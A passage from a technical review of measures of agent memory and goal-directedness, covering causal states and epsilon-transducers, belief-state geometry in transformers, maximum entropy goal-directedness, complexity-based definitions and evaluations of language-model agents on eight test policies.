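Causal states can be much more compact than a list of recent actions. In what Barnett and Crutchfield call the even process, the letter A comes only in blocks of even length, with Bs between the blocks. No fixed number of recent letters is always enough to predict the next one, because a block of As can be longer than that number. But a predictor needs to know only whether the number of As since the last B is even or odd. The even process therefore has two causal states, and its statistical complexity is again 0.92 bits.

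### Why a smaller memory won't do

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that causal states are the best possible summary of the past for predicting the future. They consider every way to sort histories into classes and make predictions from the class alone. None gives better predictions than the causal states. Any sorting that gives equally good predictions has at least as much entropy, and if the entropy is equal, the classes are the same, except perhaps for histories with probability zero.

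The proof starts from a class that mixes histories from two causal states. Its prediction blends two different predictions, which leaves more uncertainty on average than knowing which one applies. So if a sorting predicts as well as the causal states do, each of its classes must lie inside one causal state. Merging some of these classes then gives the causal states, and merging never increases entropy.

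The theorems assume that the symbols and time steps are discrete, that the statistics of the process don't change over time, and that the predictor knows the exact probabilities and uses only the process's past. Shalizi and Crutchfield also point out that "causal" here means only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another.

The theorems are about predicting a behaviour, and producing it can take less memory than predicting it. Barnett and Crutchfield give the example of a device that is either resting or ready. When resting, it copies its input and then becomes ready with probability one half. When ready, it either copies its input and stays ready or reverses its input and goes back to resting, again with equal probability. The device needs to store only one bit. But an observer can't see when it becomes ready, and has to keep track of how many steps have passed since the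 last reversal. This number has no upper limit, so there are infinitely many causal states. Long gaps are rare, so the statistical complexity is still only about 2.71 bits. For an agent with hidden random steps of this kind, statistical complexity overstates how much the agent remembers.

### From sequences to policies

A policy's actions depend on observations, so an ε-machine built from the actions alone would reflect both the policy and whatever the agent happened to observe. Barnett and Crutchfield extend the theory to systems with inputs and outputs. Applied to a policy, their definition puts two histories of observations and actions in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities of future actions for every possible sequence of future observations. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the causal states of the resulting machine, an ε-transducer, are again the unique smallest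 memory that predicts as well as the whole past does.

This definition counts the observation the agent is about to respond to as part of the future. A policy that reacts only to the present observation therefore has a single causal state and a statistical complexity of 0, however elaborate its reactions are.

An agent can pursue a goal optimally without any memory if it can see everything about its situation that matters for the task. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, in which the present state contains all the information that the past could give about the future. Such a task has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state, so this policy scores 0, like the constant policy and the coin-flipper.

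The thermostat scores 0 for this reason. So does the minimax player if it sees the whole board, even though it may search an enormous number of positions before each move. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) makes a similar criticism of ε-machines. Statistical complexity depends only on how often each state occurs, so a process with a very complicated rule for turning states into outputs can still score low.

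The cue-rememberer needs two causal states, one for "the last signal was left" and one for "the last signal was right". If both signals are equally common, its statistical complexity is 1 bit. The length of the corridor doesn't change this, as long as the agent can recognise the junction.

The value also depends on which observations the agent receives. If the signal always points left, the cue-rememberer spends all its time in one state and scores 0. Barnett and Crutchfield remove this dependence by taking the highest value over all possible sources of input. *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories* (2021) applies the same worst-case definition to an agent's strategy. It describes the causal states as the smallest memory for a classical agent, which doesn't store quantum states. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) argues that quantum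 memory can change even the ranking of two strategies.

### The eight test policies

The table below gives the number of causal states and the statistical complexity of each test policy. It assumes that all observations are equally likely, that the minimax player sees the whole board, and that the random table covers 20 steps with two possible observations at each.

| Policy | Built-in goal | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
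|---|---|---|---|
| Constant policy | no | 1 | 0 bits |
| Random table | no | up to about 65,000 | up to about 16 bits |
| Coin-flipper | no | 1 | 0 bits |
| Thermostat | yes | 1 | 0 bits |
| Minimax player | yes | 1 | 0 bits |
| Cue-rememberer | yes | 2 | 1 bit |
| Matching-pennies player | yes | 1 | 0 bits |
| Hash-chain policy | no | more than 2¹⁰⁰ | more than 100 bits |

The two highest values belong to policies without a goal. After 16 observations, the random table could have received any of 65,536 sequences. Each sequence leads to its own set of 30 entries for the remaining four steps, and since the entries are random, hardly any two sets are the same. A predictor therefore has to remember all 16 observations.

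The hash-chain policy can produce only finitely many hash values, so its actions must eventually repeat. If the hash function behaves like a random one, this takes roughly 2¹²⁸ hashes. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that a process that repeats every *p* steps has a statistical complexity of log₂ *p*, which here is well over 100 bits.

By the same formula, the agent that repeats a fixed, patternless string of 5,000 actions has a statistical complexity of log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits. An agent that takes action B once every 1,000 steps and action A the rest of the time has a statistical complexity of about 10 bits, although it only counts steps.

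### Memory and goals

A memory shows which past events make a difference to an agent's later actions. If the cue-rememberer's turn depends on a signal that it saw 50 steps earlier, no explanation that mentions only its present surroundings can be right. Some goals also require memory. A policy with a single causal state can't do better than chance in the corridor, so an observer who finds only one causal state can rule out that the agent is competently pursuing the reward there. (Results about good regulators make a related point, that an agent that controls its world well has to share information with it.)

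However, an agent can remember something without using it for any purpose. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples outputs its input from one step earlier. When the input is a series of fair coin tosses, it has two equally common causal states and a statistical complexity of 1 bit, the same as the cue-rememberer.

The amount of memory an agent uses also doesn't indicate whether it seeks or avoids the reward. An agent that remembers the signal and then always turns away from the reward has the same ε-transducer as the cue-rememberer, except that the two turns are swapped. No measure based on the number of causal states or the time spent in each can therefore distinguish the two agents. Mindermann and Armstrong's reversed planner and reward function create the same ambiguity for explanations based on program length.

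Agents with the same goal can need very different amounts of memory, because some use it to make up for what they can't see or to avoid a practical problem. If the junction looks just like the rest of the corridor, the cue-rememberer has to count its steps, which adds about 6.6 bits in a corridor of 100 steps. Many real thermostats avoid constant switching by turning the heater on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Between the two temperatures, they have to remember whether the heater is on, so they have two causal states instead of one. If the minimax player at noughts and crosses sees only its opponent's latest move, it has to remember the earlier ones. When it goes first and has a fixed rule for ties, at most 1 + 8 + 48 + 192 + 384 = 633 sequences of opposing moves can precede one of its turns, so it needs at most about 9.3 bits.

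Brodu's *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (2009) connects causal states to goals more directly. Brodu groups together all the causal states in which the same decision is best according to a given utility function. The resulting "decisional states" keep only the distinctions that matter for that function. The user has to supply the utility function, so the method shows what someone with a known goal needs to distinguish but doesn't identify the goal.

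### How the environment affects the joint record

One could also compute the ε-machine of the joint record, treating each observation-action pair as a single symbol. Its statistical complexity can be high because of the environment alone. For example, suppose an agent with the constant policy watches a screen that cycles through 1,024 different pictures in a fixed order. The joint record repeats every 1,024 steps, so its statistical complexity is 10 bits, all of which come from the screen.

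Leaving out the observations can be just as misleading. If cold and warm readings alternate, the thermostat's actions alternate too, so their statistical complexity is 1 bit even though the policy has no memory.

The ε-transducer avoids both errors. Barnett and Crutchfield note that one can derive it from the joint process if the inputs meet certain requirements. In practice, the inputs must vary enough. For example, an observer can't learn how the cue-rememberer responds to a right-hand signal if the signal always pointed left in the record.

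Renaming the actions throughout the record does not change its statistical complexity. But swapping A and B at every second step turns the constant policy's record into an alternating sequence, which raises its statistical complexity from 0 to 1 bit. Swapping them at every prime-numbered step instead makes the record's statistics change over time, so the theorems no longer apply.

### Computing and estimating statistical complexity

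Statistical complexity is easy to compute for a known ε-machine with finitely many states. One solves a set of linear equations to find how often each state occurs, then calculates the entropy of those frequencies. *Primordial Evolution in the Finitary Process Soup* (2007) represents evolving objects as ε-machines because the complexity of an ε-machine can be calculated, unlike that of a program in a universal language.

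Statistical complexity is harder to calculate from a model whose states are hidden, like the device that sometimes reverses its input. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) notes that no general closed-form expression exists for the statistical complexity of the processes such models generate. The number of causal states may be infinite, and according to *Discovering Noncritical Organization*, the states can form a fractal set or a continuum. A simple agent with a hidden random component can therefore have a statistical complexity that no finite ε-machine gives exactly.

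An observer who has only a record of behaviour must reconstruct the causal states from it. The most widely cited method, Causal State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR), comes from *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*. It starts by assuming one causal state, as for a coin, and adds another only when a statistical test justifies it. On a record of the golden mean process, it would find that A and B are about equally common after an A, while B never follows a B, so it would split the histories into two states. It then checks longer histories, up to a maximum length the user chooses. *Discovering Functional Communities in Dynamical Networks* explains that CSSR converges on the smallest adequate set of states for suitable processes with discrete symbols and time steps.

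Convergence may require a lot of data. Two possible observations and two possible actions give four possible pairs per step and over a million possible histories of ten steps. A record of 10,000 steps can contain only a small fraction of them. Computing time can also grow exponentially with history length. *Simulating and Reconstructing Neurodynamics with Epsilon-Automata* (2017) gives a worst-case running time proportional to *m*^(2*k* + 1) for *m* symbols and histories of length *k*, plus a term for the length of the record. With four symbols and histories of ten steps, the first term is about four trillion.

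If the maximum length is shorter than the corridor, the history CSSR uses before each of the cue-rememberer's turns contains the same walls whichever way the signal pointed, so the turns look like coin tosses. The hash-chain policy's actions look random at every length an observer could test, so CSSR would report a single causal state for a policy that has more than 2¹⁰⁰. As with logical depth, a practical estimate would correctly give the hash-chain policy a low score, but only because it misses the structure.

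For short records, Barnett and Crutchfield describe a Bayesian alternative that estimates the probability that each of a set of candidate ε-machines generated the data, and they explain how to adapt it to ε-transducers. The candidates can come from a complete list of small machines, which *Enumerating Finitary Processes* shows how to construct. This gives the observer a range of plausible values, provided the right machine is small enough to be on the list.

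### Users, flies and evolving machines

*Understanding the Predictive Power of Computational Mechanics and Echo State Networks* (2013) applied causal states to human behaviour on social media. It recorded each user's activity as a string of zeros and ones and used CSSR to fit a separate model to each user. The analysis was restricted to the 3,000 most active users, according to *User characterization for online social networks* (2016). The 2013 paper compared the CSSR models with echo state networks, a kind of neural network with fixed random internal connections, for predicting when people would be active. The models show how activity depends on earlier activity, but they don't show what users were trying to achieve.

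*General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures* (2019) used CSSR on neural recordings from fruit flies and found lower statistical complexity under anaesthesia. This is what one would expect if statistical complexity tracks some kind of organised activity. But an anaesthetised fly differs from an awake one in many ways besides having no goals to pursue, and the study measured neural activity rather than behaviour.

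Simulated evolution comes closer to testing for goals, because the experimenter knows what selection rewards. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011), artificial agents evolved over thousands of generations to solve a navigation task. As they became more successful, several measures of how they processed and integrated information rose. The researchers suggest that integration may be the better indicator when a task requires memory. They did not measure causal states, so the result supports only the broader idea that success at a task with hidden information is associated with internal structure.

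Another simulation suggests that a population can be structured even when its members are simple. *Objects That Make Objects* describes a population of 100,000 ε-machines that can combine to produce new ones. Each machine started with a single state, and therefore a statistical complexity of zero. Machines that could copy themselves, directly or with the help of others, did well. In later runs with a steady influx of random machines, the network of interactions was most complex at an intermediate rate of influx. The individual machines were still simple at that rate, so measuring them one at a time would have missed most of the organisation.

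### Belief states in transformers

Researchers also use causal states to study what neural networks learn. Suppose a sequence of symbols is generated by a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. Someone who knows the model but sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state. Two histories that lead to the same belief state also give the same prediction, so the belief state determines the causal state.

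Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next symbol track belief states. The model that generated their first dataset had three hidden states, so one can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle. The possible belief states form a fractal. After training, the researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the correct belief states, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the histories as a control, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

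A second experiment showed that the networks retain more information than they need to predict the next symbol. The sequence was made of groups of three bits, two random and a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. There are 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). In this case the belief states were spread over several layers of the network rather than fully contained in the last one.

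Several groups built on this result in 2026. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of symbols. Tracking each process separately takes 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for tracking all combinations of their hidden states. The trained networks used about 10. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still began with separate representations, although this made them somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later in training.

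In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open-weight language models instead of specially trained networks. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. They could still read the belief states from the language models' activations, with peak R² values from 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing part of the activations with an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse, so the models were using this information.

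But an observer who estimated the models' memory from their outputs would have found less than the activations contained. The main model's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. On 10 of the 20 processes in two of the four families, the smallest model did no better than a predictor that uses one letter.

Sequences from a hidden Markov model are also very different from natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that the hidden process determined the whole toy language in the original experiments, and tests for belief states in more realistic text. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that computational mechanics identifies what an ideal predictor must track but doesn't predict how a network will generalise to sequences outside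 its training data.

None of these experiments tests whether a network has goals. The networks had to predict sequences, and predicting those sequences accurately requires belief states. The findings are more useful for studying an agent from the outside, because they suggest that an observer could train a network on a record of the agent's behaviour and read the agent's memory states from the network's activations.

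Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, showed that this can work for two artificial agents. Each agent's actions were the other's observations. A transformer trained on the joint record represented its beliefs about each agent separately, with R² values of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, the network's predictions moved roughly 98 per cent of the way to the correct ones for the new belief, although the technique did not work for every process they tried.

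Separate representations need far fewer dimensions. If each agent has three memory states and one of the agents has three possible actions, a joint representation needs up to 26 dimensions and separate ones need at most 10. For an observer, the separation would also deal with the problem of the 1,024 pictures, since the environment's memory would no longer be mixed with the agent's.

Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process of two sequences can be presented as two transducers that respond to each other. Two coins tossed side by side fit this description just as well as a thermostat and a room do. Finding two such transducers in a record is therefore not evidence that either is an agent in any interesting sense.

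## Measures that name a goal and an environment

### Relabelling the actions

A small change to Campolo's maze solver shows a weakness that all the measures so far share. This argument is an inference from their definitions, not a published result.

The solver picks one of four moves on every square and heads for the exit. Suppose a faulty connection turns each move 90 degrees clockwise, so that up becomes right. The solver now makes almost no progress. In a straight corridor it pushes against the side wall and stays on its square.

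As tables of moves, the two policies are almost equally complex. Adding the four substitutions turns a program for one into a program for the other, and this takes a few dozen bits whether or not the program also receives the map. The substitutions take hardly any time to run, so logical depth barely changes. They also turn any model of one table into an equally good model of the other, so sophistication, effective complexity and epiplexity barely change, except near the thresholds where they are already unstable. Statistical complexity stays exactly the same.

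The record of a single run does change, because the turned agent gets stuck and repeats one action forever. But a constant record doesn't prove failure, since an agent that reaches its charging station and holds down a button there also leaves one. If an observer instead places each agent on each of a maze's 10,000 squares in turn and writes down its first move, the two records are the same string with the letters renamed.

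The requirement that a better measure be stable under recoding conflicts here with the requirement that goal-directed behaviour score higher, because a measure that ignores the names of the actions gives the solver and its turned copy the same value. To tell them apart, the observer has to supply an environment, which specifies what each action does, and a goal, which specifies which outcomes count as success.

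### Could the turned agent have a different goal?

One could reply that the turned agent is pursuing a more contrived goal, such as pressing the button that would lead to the exit if the controls were turned. This goal fits every move and is only a few dozen bits longer than "reach the exit", so a penalty for complicated goals would hardly affect it.

The contrived goal, however, is about the agent's own actions. If we allow only goals about where the agent is, no goal explains why an agent in a vertical corridor always pushes against the right-hand wall rather than the left-hand one, because both actions leave it on the same square.

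Another test is to change the environment and see whether the behaviour adapts. *discovering agents*, a post on LessWrong, quotes an example from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so by their definition it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. By the same definition, a maze solver is an agent if it relearns its moves after someone turns its controls, but not if it uses a fixed table.

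### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour. It measures how much better one can predict the agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random.

A utility function alone doesn't predict how often an agent makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. If *q* ranges over these policies, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

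MEG_U(π) = max over *q* of E_π [Σ (log *q*(action | observation) − log (1/*m*))],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions and *m* is the number of available actions. For a single decision, *q* gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β expresses how rational the agent is. It is zero for random choice and infinite for perfect choice.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and walks towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and not getting it is worth −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which reproduces the 0.8 probability exactly. This mouse scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, or exactly 1 bit.

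The same calculation gives the two maze solvers different scores. On a square in a straight corridor, let a step towards the exit be worth 1, a push against either wall 0, and a step away −1. The original solver always makes the single best move, so it scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The turned solver pushes against the right-hand wall, and any β other than zero makes that push less likely than one in four. It therefore scores 0, because random guessing is the best prediction.

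But if the controls are rotated by 180 degrees, the agent always walks away from the exit and again scores 2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that minimises a utility function can score as high as one that maximises it, because neither result is likely to happen by chance. They suggest making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance. This determines the sign that is ambiguous in Mindermann and Armstrong's reversed pair, but only because the observer has specified which outcome is good.

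If the goal is unknown, one can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The class must exclude arbitrary functions of the agent's own actions, since every deterministic policy would otherwise get the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier variables, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for some utility function of those variables as for any utility function of the distant outcome. For example, if an agent is goal-directed towards an outcome next week and can affect it only through tomorrow's events, it is also goal-directed towards tomorrow's events. An observer therefore doesn't always have to look far into the future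 to detect goal-directedness.

They tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent earns 10 at the goal, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. Measured against the environment's reward, a policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 (in natural logarithms), and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. When they used a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function over the grid's squares, the same two policies scored 26.1 and 2.9.

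The fitted utility function explained the behaviour much better than the reward the policies were meant to pursue. A likely reason is that these policies make serious mistakes as often as harmless ones, whereas MEG is based on a model in which serious mistakes are rarer. A high score therefore shows that some goal predicts the behaviour well, but the best-fitting goal may not be the one the agent was built to pursue.

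A second experiment used optimal policies and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the fitted utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, behaviour that a narrower goal described well.

### Agents, devices and random rewards

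Orseau and colleagues let explanations with a goal compete against explanations without one. A "device" is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a system described by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | record) / P(device | record) = [P(agent) / P(device)] × [P(record | agent) / P(record | device)].

Each probability of the record is an average over many possible agents or devices. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the method gives simpler utility functions more weight and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but occasionally acts at random. Suppose the best description of a record takes 60 bits with a goal and 80 without one. If an agent and a device were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about a million to one in favour of an agent. A thermostat's record takes about as many bits to describe with a goal as without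 one, so it barely changes the odds.

Instead of weighing individual goals, one can ask how many goals a policy would be good for. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy. One draws a policy at random from all deterministic policies. The other draws a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

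G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. If the second method produces a certain policy one time in a thousand, that policy's G is about 1,000. A stricter version assigns rewards to only a few transitions between states, because an agent has to plan further ahead when rewards are sparse.

Calculating these probabilities directly is rarely feasible, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a policy a probability *p* of coming from a random reward, Bayes' rule gives G = *p*/(1 − *p*). In small random environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left the state unchanged, which optimal policies did less often. The turned maze solver does this in every straight corridor, so it would probably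 score low.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token of the text, and others from only one or ten random tokens per sequence. A classifier that read the models' activations could distinguish the two groups, even on a second set of problems. But learning from fewer tokens is quite different from planning for a distant reward. The experiment shows that a training method leaves traces in a network, but it is weak evidence that those traces indicate a goal.

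### Goals that are simpler than the policy

Vanessa Kosoy's definition requires the policy to achieve something that no simple policy could. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + *g*.

Here C measures complexity, and D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior that favours simple environments. Any policy that matches the agent's performance must be at least *g* bits more complex than the goal and the beliefs together.

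This excludes a reward function that merely restates the policy, because such a function is about as complex as the policy, which makes *g* about zero. The definition instead selects goals that are much simpler than the policy.

If C is Kolmogorov complexity, *g* can't exceed K(π), because π does as well as itself. Seven of the eight test policies have short rules, so all seven, including the four with a built-in goal, score low. Kosoy's other version of C adds terms for memory and the logarithm of computing time to the program's length. Suppose we set the memory term to zero and count one bit for each doubling of the time. A full search of the 40-turn game considered earlier, with its 10⁵⁹ or so lines of play, then adds about 196 bits, while checking who has won takes almost no time. The minimax player could therefore have a *g* of roughly 200 bits, provided that no shortcut exists. The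 hash-chain policy should score about zero, because checking whether an action matches the hash chain takes as much computation as producing the action.

Kosoy also conjectured that a highly intelligent policy has a well-defined goal. If true, this would limit Mindermann and Armstrong's result, but Kosoy later thought that the formal statement was false. Xu and Rivera note that computing a definition like Kosoy's requires searching over all utility functions.

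Adam Shimi proposed several numbers instead of one. A goal in this scheme is a rule that picks out a set of target states in each of many environments, and it must be simpler than the program it is meant to explain. Each goal then has a "focus", which consists of four values:

- its complexity;
- generalisation, the share of environments and starting points from which the system reaches the goal, with a deduction if random moves would reach it easily;
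- efficiency, the number of steps an optimal policy needs divided by the number the system takes;
- explainability, or how well a policy trained to reach the goal predicts the system's actions.

Shimi also compares the last value with the predictions of a simple mechanical model. The maze solver would have high generalisation and efficiency for "reach the exit", and the turned solver would have almost none. Shimi presents these values as material for a definition and leaves several parameters open. Like Kosoy's definition, they involve Kolmogorov complexity, and computing them requires knowing how the system behaves in every environment.

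### What a successful regulator knows about its world

A thermostat makes the temperature of a room more predictable. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses this effect to define success without a utility function. A world W and a regulator R are two deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps, and the observer records some output of the world, such as the temperature. The regulator is good if the record is simpler with the regulator than without it:

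Δ = K(record without R) − K(record with R) > 0.

Ruffini then asks whether a good regulator must contain a model of its world, a question that goes back to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's work of 1970. "Model" here means shared information, the number of bits one saves by describing W and R together:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R).

The main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of any pair of programs, given the regulated record *x*:

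P(W, R | *x*) ≤ *c* × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ), where *c* is a constant.

The proof uses the rule that each extra bit in an explanation halves its probability, so the probability of the pair is about 2^(K(*x*) − K(W, R)). W can produce the unregulated record by itself, so K(W) is at least about as large as the complexity of that record. Substituting this into the formula for M gives the bound.

Ruffini goes too far in concluding that a large gap Δ makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with its world. Suppose a machine prints 10,000 random digits unless someone holds down a button, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that always takes action A, which holds down the button, creates a gap of about 10,000 bits. But this regulator takes only a few dozen bits to describe, and the information it shares with its world, M, can't exceed the regulator's complexity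 by more than a small amount.

The theorem still holds, since it gives this pair a probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the probability is that small because of the machine's random digits, which are already known from the run without the regulator. Ruffini notes that the probability is conditional only on the regulated record. It does follow that, among pairs with the same K(W) and K(R), each additional bit of shared information doubles the probability.

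The method is easy to apply. One records the output with and without the regulator, compresses both records with the same program and compares the lengths. Ruffini discusses a simple thermostat that keeps the temperature cycling within a narrow band. The thermostat qualifies as a good regulator but fails the stricter internal model principle of control theory, under which perfect regulation requires a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

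However, simplicity is only a rough substitute for a goal. A miswired thermostat that drives the sensor to the top of its scale and holds it there also produces a very simple record. And some goals make the record more complex. If the matching-pennies player always shows heads, a clever opponent wins every round and the results are constant. If it plays randomly, the results are random too, so the better strategy has a negative gap of about one bit per round. (Ruffini's theorem doesn't cover true coin tosses, but the compression test can still be applied to them.)

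### The eight test policies

The table below gives the MEG of each policy for one named goal, and Kosoy's *g* when computing time counts towards complexity. All values are inferences from the definitions. The two actions of the random table, the coin-flipper and the hash-chain policy switch a heater on and off, so that these policies have a goal they could achieve.

| Policy | Built-in goal | Named goal | MEG, bits per action | Kosoy's *g* |
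|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant policy | no | reach a target that may be on either side | 0 | low |
| Random table | no | steady temperature | about 0 | almost certainly low |
| Coin-flipper | no | steady temperature | 0 | low |
| Thermostat | yes | steady temperature | up to 1 | low |
| Minimax player | yes | win the game | up to 4.9 with 30 legal moves | high if no shortcut exists |
| Cue-rememberer | yes | reward at the junction | 1 at the junction | low |
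| Matching-pennies player | yes | match the opponent's coin | 0 | low |
| Hash-chain policy | no | steady temperature | about 0 | about 0 |

MEG gives the right answer for seven of the eight. It scores the hash-chain policy at about zero because the policy's actions don't help control the temperature. Practical estimates of depth and statistical complexity also gave this policy a low value, but only because they missed the computation. MEG's result depends on the environment. If the target is always on the left, the constant policy also scores 1 bit per action.

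The matching-pennies player scores zero because MEG measures improvement over random guessing, and random play is the player's best strategy. An observer could still find out what random play achieves by replacing it with other policies and seeing them lose. This would distinguish the game from a coin tossed for no purpose, but it would not show that the player chose to randomise because of the game.

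*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates a related problem with two mice competing for cheese. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse has to guess which. MEG models a single agent in an environment that doesn't reason about the agent. Game theory can represent the competition, but the calculations quickly become intractable.

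Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a goal has no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. MEG can distinguish these goals only in environments where they require different actions. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That is a fair description of MEG, but a score can still be informative once the observer has stated the goal and the environment.

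A measure that names a goal also needs someone to supply that goal, or at least a class of candidates, and the score may be misleadingly low if the true goal is not among them. MacDermott and colleagues add that one must be able to run other policies in the environment, so a passive record is not enough. The score also applies only to the situations the agent meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads them to different situations.

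### Measurements on language-model agents

An agent may fail because it isn't trying or because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations with the formula

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the agent's abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with an error of about 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues first tested only how accurately the model could estimate a block's height. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, and the simulated agent reaches 19 cm and the model 17 cm, then GD is 0.5.

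They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed well below its abilities. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

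Under the formula, the turned maze solver may count as fully goal-directed if a separate test shows that it can't move in the direction it intends, because the best result it could get with its abilities is then also poor. This is correct if someone has tampered with the controls of an agent that is trying to get out. For the matching-pennies player, all three results in the formula are equal, so GD is zero divided by zero.

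In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a map and asked it to move to a goal square. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the map, or swapped the start and the goal. This is the counterpart of turning the agent's controls, because an agent pursuing the goal should change its moves to match. The model did so, and its performance did not differ significantly.

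In other tests, the model succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door. When the door was removed, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A measure based only on the final goal would class these moves as random errors, despite their obvious pattern.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations and recovered a rough internal map of the agent's and the goal's positions. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. The map helps distinguish an agent that heads for the wrong square because it is mistaken from one that isn't heading for the goal at all. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes testing for beliefs from outputs alone, by asking a model about the same uncertain fact in many ways and checking whether a single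 hidden number, its degree of belief, predicts all the answers.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agency, describes a test that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law about intent. The test grades how well a system keeps to its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. Purely reactive behaviour gets the lowest grade, which would presumably apply to a thermostat and to any maze solver that needs only its current position. This would underrate the maze solver, just as statistical complexity underrates agents without memory.

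### Complexity as a penalty and a screen

Once an observer has named a class of goals, complexity can help guard against lucky fits. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at every step. The chance that any given goal and β, chosen in advance, predict the agent's record at least *s* bits better than random guessing is at most 2⁻ˢ. An observer who tries a million goals can then expect a best score of up to about 20 bits by luck alone. The observer can correct for this by subtracting the length of each goal's description (including β) from its score. With a suitable code for the goals, the chance that any of them still has *s* bits left over is again at most 2⁻ˢ.

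The penalty has to be Kolmogorov complexity or some other measure of total length, because sophistication and effective complexity would penalise some contrived goals too little. For example, a goal might reward exactly the 10,000 actions in a coin-flipper's record. Both measures treat the random details of this goal as accidental and give it a low value. A penalty based on total length would be about 10,000 bits, enough to cancel the whole score.

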